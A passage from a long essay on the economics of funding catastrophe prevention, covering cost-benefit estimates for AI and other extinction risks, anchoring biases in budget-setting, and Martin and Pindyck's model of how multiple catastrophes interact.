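A critic could still reject the price put on a life. At Chevalier's asteroid-based $0.75 million per life, Shulman and Thornley's benefit would be only $69 billion. They instead test a value of $100,000 per year of healthy life saved, which makes their 0.1-point cut in risk worth $412 billion, barely enough to cover the cost. American medical researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000 a year, which would halve the benefit and make the full list too expensive if it cut risk by 0.1 points, though not if it cut risk by 0.5. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since it became popular in the mid-1990s.

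The right price could also be higher than the standard one. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, suggests that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because people can leave children behind when they die, while extinction would leave no descendants.

### Whose probability?

Growiec and Prettner produce some of the largest figures in this literature. They imagine that AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy, which then grows by 5–40% a year. They ask what share of consumption a planner would give up, every year forever, to be certain that the AI will never destroy humanity. The planner would give up about 87% if the chance of immediate extinction is 10%, the economy grows by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. If there is instead a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed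 by a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up 25% with the same growth and discount rates, and at least 12% with any of the rates they consider.

This last case is the source of their claim that even Yann LeCun's low estimate of the danger would justify at least 10% of consumption. The comparison is misleading because LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%, while the two 1% chances add up to about 2% and apply only if AI takes over. In the scenario that Growiec and Prettner associate with LeCun, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving and then a 1% chance of taking over, so the overall chance of a takeover is 0.5%. Allowing for this lowers the 25% to roughly 0.14% of consumption. For the United States that is still about $27 billion a year, nearly 50 times what the main donors gave to AI safety worldwide in 2025. But this figure is a willingness to pay, and Growiec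 and Prettner don't estimate how much the money would reduce the risk.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the separate objection that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) would harm people, even though its incentives might lead it to help them instead. A planner can account for this by using the same method with a lower probability of harm. For example, someone who sees a 2% chance of a misaligned superintelligence, and thinks half of such systems would leave people unharmed, should use a 1% risk.

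Forecasting tournaments are another source of probabilities. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%, as quoted by Growiec and Prettner. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.05% per decade, or 161,000 expected American deaths. At Shulman and Thornley's $7 million per life and 7% discount rate, eliminating the risk for a decade would be worth about $570 billion. The superforecasters' 2.1% estimate also covers smaller disasters, and including these at the minimum toll of a tenth of humanity raises the value to about $830 billion.

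No programme would eliminate the whole risk, but even on the superforecasters' estimate of extinction alone, a $10 billion AI programme would need to remove less than 2% of it to pay for itself. In Jones's baseline model, with or without the correction, a risk of 0.05% justifies no spending. People who accept the same forecast can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the budget, depending on how much they expect the first few billion dollars to reduce the risk.

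### Cheaper lives elsewhere

A catastrophe programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives per dollar than other uses of the money. If Shulman and Thornley's list cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent about 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at $80,000 each. If it cut the risk by 0.5 points, the cost would fall to $16,000 each. GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, so a donor who cared equally about everyone now alive should give to those charities before paying for the full list.

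The comparison is closer for AI safety alone. To match $5,000 a life, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent 2 million expected deaths by lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. That is 27 times the reduction it needs to pass the American cost-benefit test, and 40% of what Shulman and Thornley cautiously expect from their entire list. A supporter could reasonably believe that the programme would achieve this reduction, since AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. The evidence is much weaker than for health charities, which can count how many children survive.

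The comparison with malaria clinics abroad matters less for a government than for a donor, because a government spends mainly on its own citizens. An American official who rejected the list would probably not send the money abroad instead. Even if the list reduces risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it costs about $2.2 million per expected American life saved, well below the $7 million or more that federal agencies accept for road safety. Shulman and Thornley conclude that it would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules.

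Charities may also be unable to keep saving lives at $5,000 each if they receive hundreds of billions of dollars, although this limit is less likely to matter for $10 billion. Donors who count future generations have another reply, since preventing extinction protects everyone who might live later, while a health charity mostly helps people alive now. But Shulman and Thornley's argument was meant to persuade people who don't share that concern, and this reply gives up that advantage. For private donors, the global health comparison is the hardest objection to answer without appealing to future generations.

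### The anchors move into the inputs

Cost-benefit analysis replaces one borrowed number with several inputs that are also somewhat arbitrary. The $50,000 threshold for a year of healthy life has stayed in use for three decades out of habit, much like the 0.7% aid target. Jones's 1% risk and Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point cut are round numbers that a different economist might have doubled or halved. Even simulation results depend on the ranges chosen for their inputs. When Jones raised the maximum initial risk from 2% to 10%, without any new evidence about AI, the average budget in his draft rose from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%.

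The exchange is still worthwhile because each input means something a critic can check. A reader who thinks the AI risk is 5% can replace Jones's 1% and see how the budget changes, and anyone can multiply 15.8% by ten and see that the cost exceeds the benefit. NATO's 5% target can't be tested this way. Decades of wage studies also support estimates of the value of a life, and there are surveys and tournaments, however rough, for the probability. Planners have no comparable evidence for the effect of the next dollar. Even Jones told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

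## When do anchors help, and when do they mislead?

Planners have to submit a budget even when they can't measure what the next dollar would achieve, and an anchor at least gives them a figure. There are stronger arguments for anchors than convenience, but critics can cite fifty years of experiments on how numbers distort judgement and a long record of governments repeating the previous year's mistakes.

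### The case for anchors

People can agree on an anchor while they disagree about the risk. When all ten years of cost are counted, optimal spending on AI safety in Jones's model is zero if the risk is 1%, and 8.3% of GDP a year, or about $2.4 trillion, if the risk is 5%. A committee whose members hold both views will struggle to compromise. But they might all accept that research on AI standards should get as much money as one asteroid telescope. Congress gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, more than five times what it gave the research. The committee could then set a budget of $300 million without settling the probability.

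Anchors also expose inconsistency. A minister who funds one programme generously and a similar one barely at all has to raise the second, cut the first or explain the difference. One campaigner has spent years urging the British government to judge spending on risks by its cost-effectiveness. Commenting on Shulman and Thornley's paper, the campaigner expected the technocratic parts of government to respond well when someone points out inconsistencies in their decisions, but expected more resistance to proposals that cost a lot of money or would let outsiders hold the government to account for spending too little. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that officials can take an anchor seriously without agreeing to spend more.

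The same campaigner thought that Shulman and Thornley's cautious result, $1.60 of benefit for each dollar spent, was too weak to persuade an official. The campaigner would want a return of at least $3, and would call $5 a good case, because governments often bungle good projects and the public likes to keep its money. The campaigner also cited an average return of $8.30 on public health programmes. The $3 threshold is itself an anchor, which the campaigner may have picked up while working in government but couldn't find a source for. Thornley replied that he and Shulman should put more emphasis on their higher estimates if officials expect higher returns.

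Most voters have never heard of an elasticity, but they can understand that a plan costs less than half as much as missile defence. A simple number may also bind later governments, because journalists will notice if defence spending falls from 2% of GDP to 1.5%, whereas a minister can quietly change the discount rate in a cost-benefit model. The record is mixed, though. Most NATO members missed the 2% guideline for years, and Britain wrote the 0.7% aid target into law in 2015 but cut aid to 0.5% of national income in 2021.

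An anchor can also help reveal a faulty model. Jones's draft recommended spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to reduce a 1% risk, more than four times the share that the United States spends on defence. Anyone who made that comparison had a reason to check the equations and might have noticed the missing costs. But the same comparison would sometimes count against a correct answer. The United States spent less than 2% of its GDP on defence in 1940 and more than 35% in 1944, and an analyst who proposed the 1944 share in 1940 would have looked foolish. A wide gap between a model's result and an anchor is a reason to look for mistakes in both.

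### The anchoring effect

People who start from an anchor tend to adjust it too little, even when the anchor is arbitrary. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of volunteers. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

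A starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and its median estimate was 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its median estimate was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. A planner who starts from the cost of Covid-19 and guesses how much to scale it up for a disease fifty times as deadly could also end up far too low, so it is better to write out the multiplication.

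Best guesses can act as anchors too. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the value fell outside it about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens partly because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough in either direction. Experts who supply the ranges for a budget simulation may do the same, which would make the simulation's results look more certain than they should.

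These experiments concern facts, but a budget is closer to a price. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote whether they would buy each product for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to real purchases. Students whose numbers were above the median named prices 57–107% higher than the others did. Yet over 95% of the students valued a cordless keyboard above a cordless trackball, so their rankings made sense even though their prices depended on an irrelevant number.

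Ariely and colleagues use the term "coherent arbitrariness" for valuations that are consistent with one another but start from an arbitrary number. Something similar could happen to a set of catastrophe budgets. A government might sensibly spend twice as much on pandemics as on asteroids, and half as much again on nuclear war, while the overall level came from a number that someone happened to mention first. Comparing the budgets with one another wouldn't reveal the problem.

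Later experiments found much weaker effects on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the test with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some students named the most they would pay for each product, and others named the least they would accept to sell it. The table shows the average prices that students with the lowest and highest random numbers gave for a cordless keyboard.

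| Experiment | Students | Price named | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Most they would pay | $16 | $56 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Most they would pay | $31 | $28 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 79 | Least they would accept | $39 | $47 |

Only one product in the two later experiments showed a statistically significant link between the random number and the price. The anchor also had no effect on how much students valued lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues had used a laboratory instead of a classroom, a computer's random numbers instead of social security numbers, and some different products. They accept that these changes might explain the weaker results, but an effect that disappears after such small changes isn't very robust.

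Anchoring on factual questions has held up better. In 2014 the Many Labs project, a large effort to repeat well-known psychology experiments, tested anchoring in 36 samples and found stronger effects than the original experiments had. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a recent meta-analysis of 2,601 results from across the field, puts the average difference between answers given after high and low anchors at 0.825 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical answer after a high anchor is larger than about 80% of the answers after a low one. The effect remains large after a correction for unpublished studies, but it shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is random or when people have an incentive to get the answer right.

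This gives planners little comfort. Nobody draws a budget benchmark at random, so the failed experiments with random numbers don't show that planners can ignore an irrelevant defence budget. Few officials also lose money when their department asks for the wrong amount. The closest parallel may be the courts, where judges and juries also have to put a figure on something with no market price. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis which found that prominent numbers influence damages and prison terms. It adds that lawyers could use the findings to decide how much to demand. Campaigners have the same reason to open with a large request.

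A department can measure how much benchmarks influence its own staff. Before a budget meeting, it could give half of them a high benchmark and the other half a low one, then ask each person privately for a figure. If the two halves gave similar answers, the benchmark would have had little influence. If one half asked for $2 billion and the other for $500 million, most of the higher figure would have come from the benchmark rather than from the case for the programme.

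### Insensitivity to scale

A careful planner can adjust an anchor in proportion to the size of a disaster, but the public may not value disasters that way. In 1991 researchers asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much their households would pay, through higher prices, for nets to keep migratory birds out of oil-holding ponds. Three groups of about 400 people each read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The researchers discarded 29% of the answers, mostly because people named no figure or objected to the question. The average amounts for the three groups were $80, $78 and $88, so the first group was willing to pay about 90 times as much per bird as the last.

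If people treat human deaths in the same way, what a country spends on a disaster that kills a million people is a very poor guide to what it would pay to avoid one that kills a billion. Scaling up Covid-19 spending in proportion to a larger death toll would give the budget that a consistent person should want, but voters might refuse to pay it. The values of life used in cost-benefit analysis have a similar problem if they come from surveys, although economists can compare them with the extra wages that workers earn for dangerous jobs.

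The bird survey has serious critics. Its questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so anyone who thought in percentages saw three small and similar losses. The economist Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames results like these on poor survey design, since respondents may misunderstand a vague description or doubt that the programme would work. He counts more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different quantities, and reads them as considerable evidence that people will pay more for larger quantities. He also examines an original graph that shows a difference of about 50% between what people in Toronto would pay to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes and what they would pay to protect fish in one small area, a difference famously described as "only slightly"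 more.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Carson is a leading user of these surveys, and he points out that Exxon sponsored a collection of the critics' research. Exxon, like other oil companies, could face damage claims based on such surveys. Other evidence is mixed. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that when separate groups valued a smaller and a larger set of American species, people offered significantly more to protect the larger set. When the same people valued both sets, their answers failed the test.

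Even a survey that passes a scope test may be of little use for setting a budget. The usual scope test checks only whether people will pay more for the larger quantity, so answers of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 could pass with a large enough sample. In 2012, William Desvousges, who worked on the bird survey, and two colleagues proposed criteria for judging whether the difference is big enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), dispute how Desvousges and his colleagues applied the criteria, but acknowledge that nearly all earlier surveys lack the data needed to apply them. This literature is therefore little help to a planner deciding whether a disaster ten times as large deserves twice the budget or ten times the budget.

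### Last year's budget

The most common anchor in government is last year's budget. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined budgets for 37 American domestic agencies over 12 years. In a third of the 444 cases, the new budget was within 5% of the old one. It was within 10% in just over half, and within 30% in almost three quarters.

Budgeting in small steps spares people from justifying every programme from scratch each year, which nobody has time to do. It also protects good programmes from a brief change of mood. But it lets errors persist too. If a programme starts at a tenth of the right size and grows by 5% a year, it will take about 47 years to reach the right size, even if that size stays the same.

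Large budget changes do happen. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), political scientists Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues compared budgets in several Western democracies. Most annual changes were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would predict. They argue that governments neglect a problem until they can no longer ignore it, then overreact to make up for the delay. A crisis often forces the change, as Covid-19 did for pandemic preparedness and September 11 did for counter-terrorism.

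After a crisis, the higher budget can become the starting point for later small changes. This favours dangers that have recently killed people over those that have not, such as nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, whose budgets have to grow from a small base. A planner who used counter-terrorism spending as an anchor would be copying the reaction to one day's attacks as well as whatever the government has learned about terrorism since.

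Budget increases don't always last. American counter-terrorism spending stayed high for more than a decade, while the OECD expects aid for most infectious diseases to fall sharply. A likely reason is that the counter-terrorism money created permanent agencies with staff and offices to defend, while much of the Covid-19 money paid for temporary programmes. Campaigners who want a lasting increase may therefore do better to ask for an institution than for a larger one-off sum.

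### Floors, ceilings and convenient comparisons

A campaigner who proposes a minimum can't stop a finance ministry from treating it as enough. On the OECD's broad count, the United States already spends more than three times the G20 panel's minimum for pandemic preparedness, so an official looking for savings could quote the panel in support of a cut. Without that figure, the official would have to argue about what the money buys.

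Ariely and colleagues offer some evidence on how far a low number can pull a figure down. They played an unpleasant noise to people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked how much money they would want to hear it again. People who had seen no price asked for 44 cents on average. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for 60 cents, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. The high offer shifted the average by 16 cents and the low offer by only 4, although the high offer was closer to what people wanted anyway. A low benchmark may therefore reduce a budget by less than a high one increases it, but an experiment with noises and small sums is thin evidence for how a treasury behaves.

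Spending targets also reward spending even when it doesn't make people safer. Suppose a country aims to spend $1 billion a year on its vaccine stockpile, and its scientists learn to make the same vaccines for half the price. The country misses its target by $500 million, although its people are just as safe as before. To meet the target, the health ministry could buy more vaccines, which might be sensible, or something useless. A target for the number of people the stockpile could protect wouldn't create this problem.

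Finally, each side can choose the comparison that suits it. An American official who wants more money for preventing nuclear war can point to the $20.4 billion budget for warheads. A colleague who wants less can point to the $300 million for asteroids, another danger that could kill billions. The first figure is 68 times the second, and neither official has to misstate anything. Even an equal split between several risks, which looks neutral, favours whoever drew up the list.

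### How to test an anchor

A reader who doesn't know the right budget can still test an anchor by asking whether its author chose it before knowing what figure it would give. NATO's 2% and the White House's comparison with missile defence both do badly on this test, because officials chose these anchors already knowing the figures. A department could avoid suspicion of choosing an anchor for its figure by publishing a selection rule before looking up the budgets. For example, it could commit to using the programme whose risk is closest in probability and death toll.

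An anchor is also more credible when a second anchor gives a similar answer. Asteroid defence spending implied that cutting the risk of an AI disaster by half a percentage point is worth $1.3 trillion, and the Covid-19 response implied $1.9 trillion, which is close for such rough estimates. Agreement is stronger evidence when the anchors come from separate decisions with different flaws. These two decisions were separate, but American voters and politicians shaped both. If Americans undervalue rare disasters in general, both figures could be too low even though they agree.

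The last test is whether the anchor responds to new evidence about the risk. Halving the estimated probability of a catastrophe would change a budget based on expected loss, but not one set as a share of GDP. Some stability is useful, because laboratories can't hire and dismiss scientists each time a forecast changes. A reasonable compromise is to fix the budget for a few years and set a date to reconsider the risk.

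The G20 panel's benchmarks for pandemics illustrate these tests. The panel's range of 0.1–0.2% of GDP runs roughly from what the world spent before Covid-19 to what it spent in 2022, so the panel may have chosen it with existing budgets in mind. For the United States, the range comes to $29–58 billion a year. That is more than five times what the country would spend under the panel's other benchmark, a share of the defence budget for biological security. Biological security may be a narrower category, but a gap this wide needs an explanation.

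Neither benchmark tracks the danger from disease. The biological security target rises whenever Congress spends more on defence, even if no virus has become more dangerous. The itemised estimate from the World Health Organization and the World Bank is easier to update when the evidence changes.

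## How does the number of risks change the budget for each?

An anchor that gives a clear figure for one risk becomes ambiguous when a planner has ten. For example, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19. A planner could treat 4% as the amount a country can spare for all catastrophes and give each of the ten risks 0.4%, or treat it as the price of dealing with one catastrophe and give each risk 4%. The second approach would total 40% of GDP, more than ten times what the United States spends on defence.

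The origin of a figure usually shows whether it covers one risk or several. The Covid-19 response and NASA's asteroid budget each dealt with a single danger, so they can anchor a budget for one risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion pays for a list of measures, so a planner can divide it between risks but shouldn't multiply it by the number of risks. Shares of national income are easy to misread. Jones supports spending 1% of GDP on AI risk alone, and a campaigner who turns this into "1% of GDP for catastrophic risks" leaves AI only what remains after pandemics and nuclear war are funded.

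Multiplying spending by the number of risks also has a limit, because a country that has paid for nine programmes has less left to spend on a tenth. Two economists have estimated the size of this effect.

### A plague and a drought

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) begins with a simple example. People consume one unit today and would consume one unit at a later date, but two disasters, a plague and a drought, are certain to strike by then. Each halves consumption, so together they reduce it to a quarter of a unit.

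The satisfaction people get at each date is −1 divided by their consumption, so it falls faster as they get poorer. Economists call this a risk aversion of 2, which means an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. The value of preventing the disasters then follows in four steps.

1. If both disasters strike, total satisfaction is −1 today and −4 later, or −5.
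2. If the country prevents only the plague, the total is −1 − 2 = −3 before it pays anything. Giving up 40% of consumption at both dates would bring this back to −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5, so preventing the plague is worth at most 40% of consumption.
3. If the country prevents both, the total is −2 before it pays. Giving up 60% would bring this back to −2 ÷ 0.4 = −5, so preventing both is worth 60%.
4. If there had never been a drought to worry about, preventing the plague would have raised the total from −3 to −2. That is worth only 33%.

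The drought therefore makes preventing the plague more valuable, because people who are already poor suffer more from a further loss. But preventing both disasters is worth 60% of people's consumption rather than 80%, because people who have already given up 40% find any further sacrifice harder.

If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption and is worth 40% on its own, the usual cost-benefit rule favours preventing both. That raises total satisfaction from −5, the level with neither prevented, to −4.73, but preventing just one raises it further, to −4.62. After paying to stop the plague, a country would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to stop the drought, slightly less than the 35% it would cost.

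### Benefits add and costs multiply

Martin and Pindyck's full model has many kinds of catastrophe, which arrive at random, can strike repeatedly and reduce consumption permanently. It expresses the WTP to prevent each kind, w, and the cost of preventing it, τ, as permanent shares of consumption. It then converts both to a scale based on satisfaction:

B = (1 − w)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1

K = (1 − τ)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1

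where η is risk aversion. When η is 2, B is simply w ÷ (1 − w), so a WTP of 10% becomes 0.111 and a WTP of 50% becomes 1. The best set of programmes is the one with the highest score on

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Martin and Pindyck's phrase for this is "benefits add, costs multiply". If each programme has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, one programme scores 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33, two also score 3 ÷ 2.25 = 1.33, and three score only 4 ÷ 3.375 = 1.19. (The plague and drought don't follow this formula exactly, because that example covers only two dates. The formula would value preventing both at 57%, not 60%.)

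A country that is already paying for one large programme should therefore demand more from the next, which is worthwhile only if its B ÷ K is greater than 1 plus the B of the first. In Martin and Pindyck's example, with a risk aversion of 3, preventing a major catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, while preventing a lesser one is worth 20% and costs 10%. The lesser programme costs half of what it is worth, but its B ÷ K of 2.39 is below the 6.25 required once the major programme is under way, so the country should not fund it.

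Dealing with the worst danger first and then moving down the list can also lead a government to the wrong choice. In another of their examples, with a risk aversion of 2, preventing one catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Preventing either of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If the government could afford only one programme, it should choose the 50% one, which scores 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but the best choice is to prevent only the two cheaper ones, which scores 1.41. To be sure of finding the best set, a planner may have to compare every possible combination, of which there are 128 for seven catastrophes.

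### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck then apply the formula to seven real dangers, using numbers they call rough. They assume that a pandemic strikes about once in 50 years and kills 3.5% of the population, which they treat as equivalent to a 17.5% fall in consumption. They give a climate catastrophe a 0.4% chance of arriving each year and assume it cuts consumption by 20%. Floods and storms are much more frequent, but each one cuts consumption by only about 1%.

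The table shows results for a risk aversion of 2. All values and costs are shares of consumption. The "only threat" column shows the results of Martin and Pindyck's formula for a single catastrophe, using the same inputs.

| Catastrophe | Value of preventing it if it were the only threat | Value with the other six present | Cost | In the best set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 12.5% | 15.9% | 2% | Yes |
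| Nuclear terrorism | 6.3% | 8.6% | 3% | Yes |
| Floods | 4.3% | 6.1% | 2% | Yes |
| Storms | 3.5% | 5.1% | 2% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3.2% | 4.7% | 3% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4% | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1% | No |
| Sum | 33.9% | 46.3% | 17% | |

Martin and Pindyck consider seven potential catastrophes. Preventing any one of them while the other six remain possible is worth more than it costs, so under the usual rule the government would prevent all seven. Martin and Pindyck find that it should prevent only five. The separate values of preventing each catastrophe add up to 46.3% of consumption, but preventing all seven together is worth 33.9%.

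The usual rule would prevent all seven risks at a cost of 15.8% of consumption, compared with 11.4% for preventing the best five. Because the extra spending would also remove two dangers, following the rule would leave people worse off by the equivalent of only about 1% of consumption.

The choice of risk aversion matters more. If it is 4 instead of 2, the government should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The value of preventing a climate catastrophe rises from 4.8% to 18%, because higher risk aversion gives much more weight to rare but severe losses. Martin and Pindyck regard the level of risk aversion as a choice for policymakers, so their model can't determine whether the government should prevent a climate catastrophe.

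Several of the other inputs are little more than guesses. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck average estimates of 7% and 0.5% a year and round the result to 4%. They assume that bioterrorism is equally likely. They know of no published estimate of the cost of preventing pandemics, so they use 2% of GDP. They leave out nuclear war and asteroids.

A simpler test is whether a programme's value in the "only threat" column exceeds its cost. This test picks the right five catastrophes to prevent, and the right four when risk aversion is 4. That is partly luck, but the model does guarantee that a programme worth its cost against a single threat is also worth its cost when there are others. The other threats raise the programme's value if the country leaves them in place, and if it removes them all, the programme is worth the same share of remaining consumption as it would have been alone.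 But the test can be too strict, because it would reject both programmes in the plague and drought example, where preventing one is better than preventing neither.

The need for a special rule also depends on whether, in the model, disasters and prevention change the level of consumption or its growth rate. A referee pointed out that if both changed the growth rate, the usual rule would work for each catastrophe separately. Martin and Pindyck consider that assumption much less reasonable. Their choice to model costs as changes in the level seems right for a programme that needs roughly the same share of income each year, such as a disease surveillance network.

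### What ten risks are worth together

The same model shows how far a planner should reduce the figure for each risk as the list gets longer. If N risks each have the same WTP, w, and risk aversion is 2, then preventing all of them is worth N times

w ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × w)

The table shows the resulting share for each risk.

| Number of risks | WTP of 10% each | WTP of 1% each | WTP of 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
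| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.0999% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 0.96% | 0.0996% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.92% | 0.0991% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 0.84% | 0.0981% |

If ten risks are each worth 10% of consumption alone, they are jointly worth 52.6%, so the figure for each falls by almost half. If each is worth 1% alone, they are jointly worth 9.2%, and the figure for each falls by only 8%. Changing the level of risk aversion has little effect on this result. As risk aversion rises from 1 to 4, the per-risk figure for ten risks falls from 6.5% to 4.0% in the 10% case, and from 0.96% to 0.85% in the 1% case.

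This correction applies only to a WTP that already allows for the other risks. Martin and Pindyck observe that studies of climate policy look at climate change in isolation, and a WTP from such a study needs no reduction. With a risk aversion of 2, the values calculated for each threat alone add up exactly to the joint value, which is why the "only threat" column in the table of seven catastrophes sums to the correct 33.9%. With a higher risk aversion, the joint value is greater than the sum. Reducing a WTP from a single-risk study to allow for nine other risks would make the budget too small.

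The correction is also small at the level of spending that governments usually discuss. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of minor catastrophes, where preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. At a risk aversion of 2, the government should stop after preventing 17 of them, when it would be spending nearly 23% of consumption. A government spending 1% of GDP on all its catastrophe programmes is far below that limit, and would gain more from checking whether its anchor was meant for one risk or for ten than from applying the correction.

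### Disasters that leave no survivors

In Martin and Pindyck's model, people survive each disaster and are poorer when the next one strikes. The arithmetic changes if a disaster kills everyone. If there are two independent risks of extinction, with chances of 10% and 20%, humanity survives both with a probability of 90% × 80% = 72%.

| Risks removed | Chance of survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | |
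| The 10% risk | 80% | 8 points |
| The 20% risk | 90% | 18 points |
| Both | 100% | 28 points |

Removing the 10% risk gains only 8 percentage points, because a fifth of the time the other risk would kill everyone anyway. If the 20% risk is already gone, removing the 10% risk gains the full 10 points. So the other risks now make each programme less valuable instead of more, and removing both risks gains 2 points more than the sum of the separate gains.

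With ten independent risks of 10% each, the chance of survival is 35%. Removing one risk raises the chance of survival by 3.9 percentage points if the other nine remain, and by 10 points if the other nine have already been removed. A government therefore has less reason to start if it can deal with only one of the risks than if it can deal with all ten.

A small reduction in the most dangerous risk can improve the overall chance of survival more than a much larger reduction in a lesser risk. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) compares two programmes for a world with a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. One programme raises the 4% to 9%, and the other raises the 40% to 80%. The first is better because it gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both catastrophes (9% × 40%), while the second gives a 3.2%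 chance (4% × 80%).

Few people think humanity's chances are that bad. A commenter on Elga's forum summary of the paper argued that if every risk is below about 10%, a planner can just add up the reductions. Elga agreed that the effect is modest then. He calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the 90% chance is worth 10% more than the same improvement in the 99% chance. He added that Toby Ord had made the same point about small risks in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

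Ord estimates the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. If the three risks were independent and each catastrophe would kill everyone, removing the danger from nuclear war would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by 4.4 percentage points instead of 5. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about the 5%.

Health economists have studied a similar problem for individuals. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, note that funders typically judge programmes such as measles vaccination and malaria prevention only by their effect on the target disease. They argue that this may greatly understate the benefit when several diseases threaten the same people. A child vaccinated against measles is more likely to live long enough to benefit from a malaria net, so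 the vaccine makes the net a better investment.

*Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, a related working paper by Dow, Philipson and colleagues, starts from the fact that a person can die only once. If a man's heart will fail at 70 and his lungs at 75, treating only his lungs won't extend his life, and treating only his heart will extend it by at most five years. People should therefore spend on the most immediate cause of death until the others are equally pressing. The economist Chang looked for the conditions under which health investments reinforce one another in this way, and found that when those conditions don't hold, some investments may become substitutes, so that spending more on one is a reason to spend less on another.

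The effect of other risks is largest for people who value the distant future. The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* argues that reducing extinction risk is much less valuable when the overall risk is high, although many philosophers who believe the risk is high conclude the opposite. If the chance of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to survive another 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds one more. If the chance is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only four more, and cutting this century's risk to 19% adds a twentieth of a century, so the same one-point cut is worth 20 times as much when the risk is 1%.

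This calculation assumes that the danger never goes away. If humanity could expect to be safe after this century, a one-percentage-point cut in risk now would keep most of its value even in the more dangerous world. Governments that count only people now alive can also largely ignore later dangers. A risk of 20% a century is about 8.5% over forty years, so later dangers would reduce those people's gain by less than a tenth.

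### Disasters that kill some people

Pandemics fall between the two cases, because they kill some people and leave most alive. Martin and Pindyck (2020) add deaths to their earlier model in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. They assume the value of a statistical life is seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime. At a risk aversion of 3, this makes a death about as bad as losing three quarters of one's consumption.

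Martin and Pindyck's more cautious scenario has two threats. A pandemic arrives about once every 50 years and kills 4% of the population on average. An economic slump arrives about every 13 years and permanently cuts consumption by an average of 12%. With a risk aversion of 3, people would give up around 10% of consumption to end pandemics and 23% to end slumps. Under Martin and Pindyck's formulas, ending both is worth about 29% of consumption.

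The threat of slumps makes ending pandemics more valuable, just as the drought made ending the plague more valuable. Without that threat, ending pandemics would be worth about a third less. The extinction arithmetic hardly applies here, because 96% of people survive an average pandemic and can benefit from protection against a slump.

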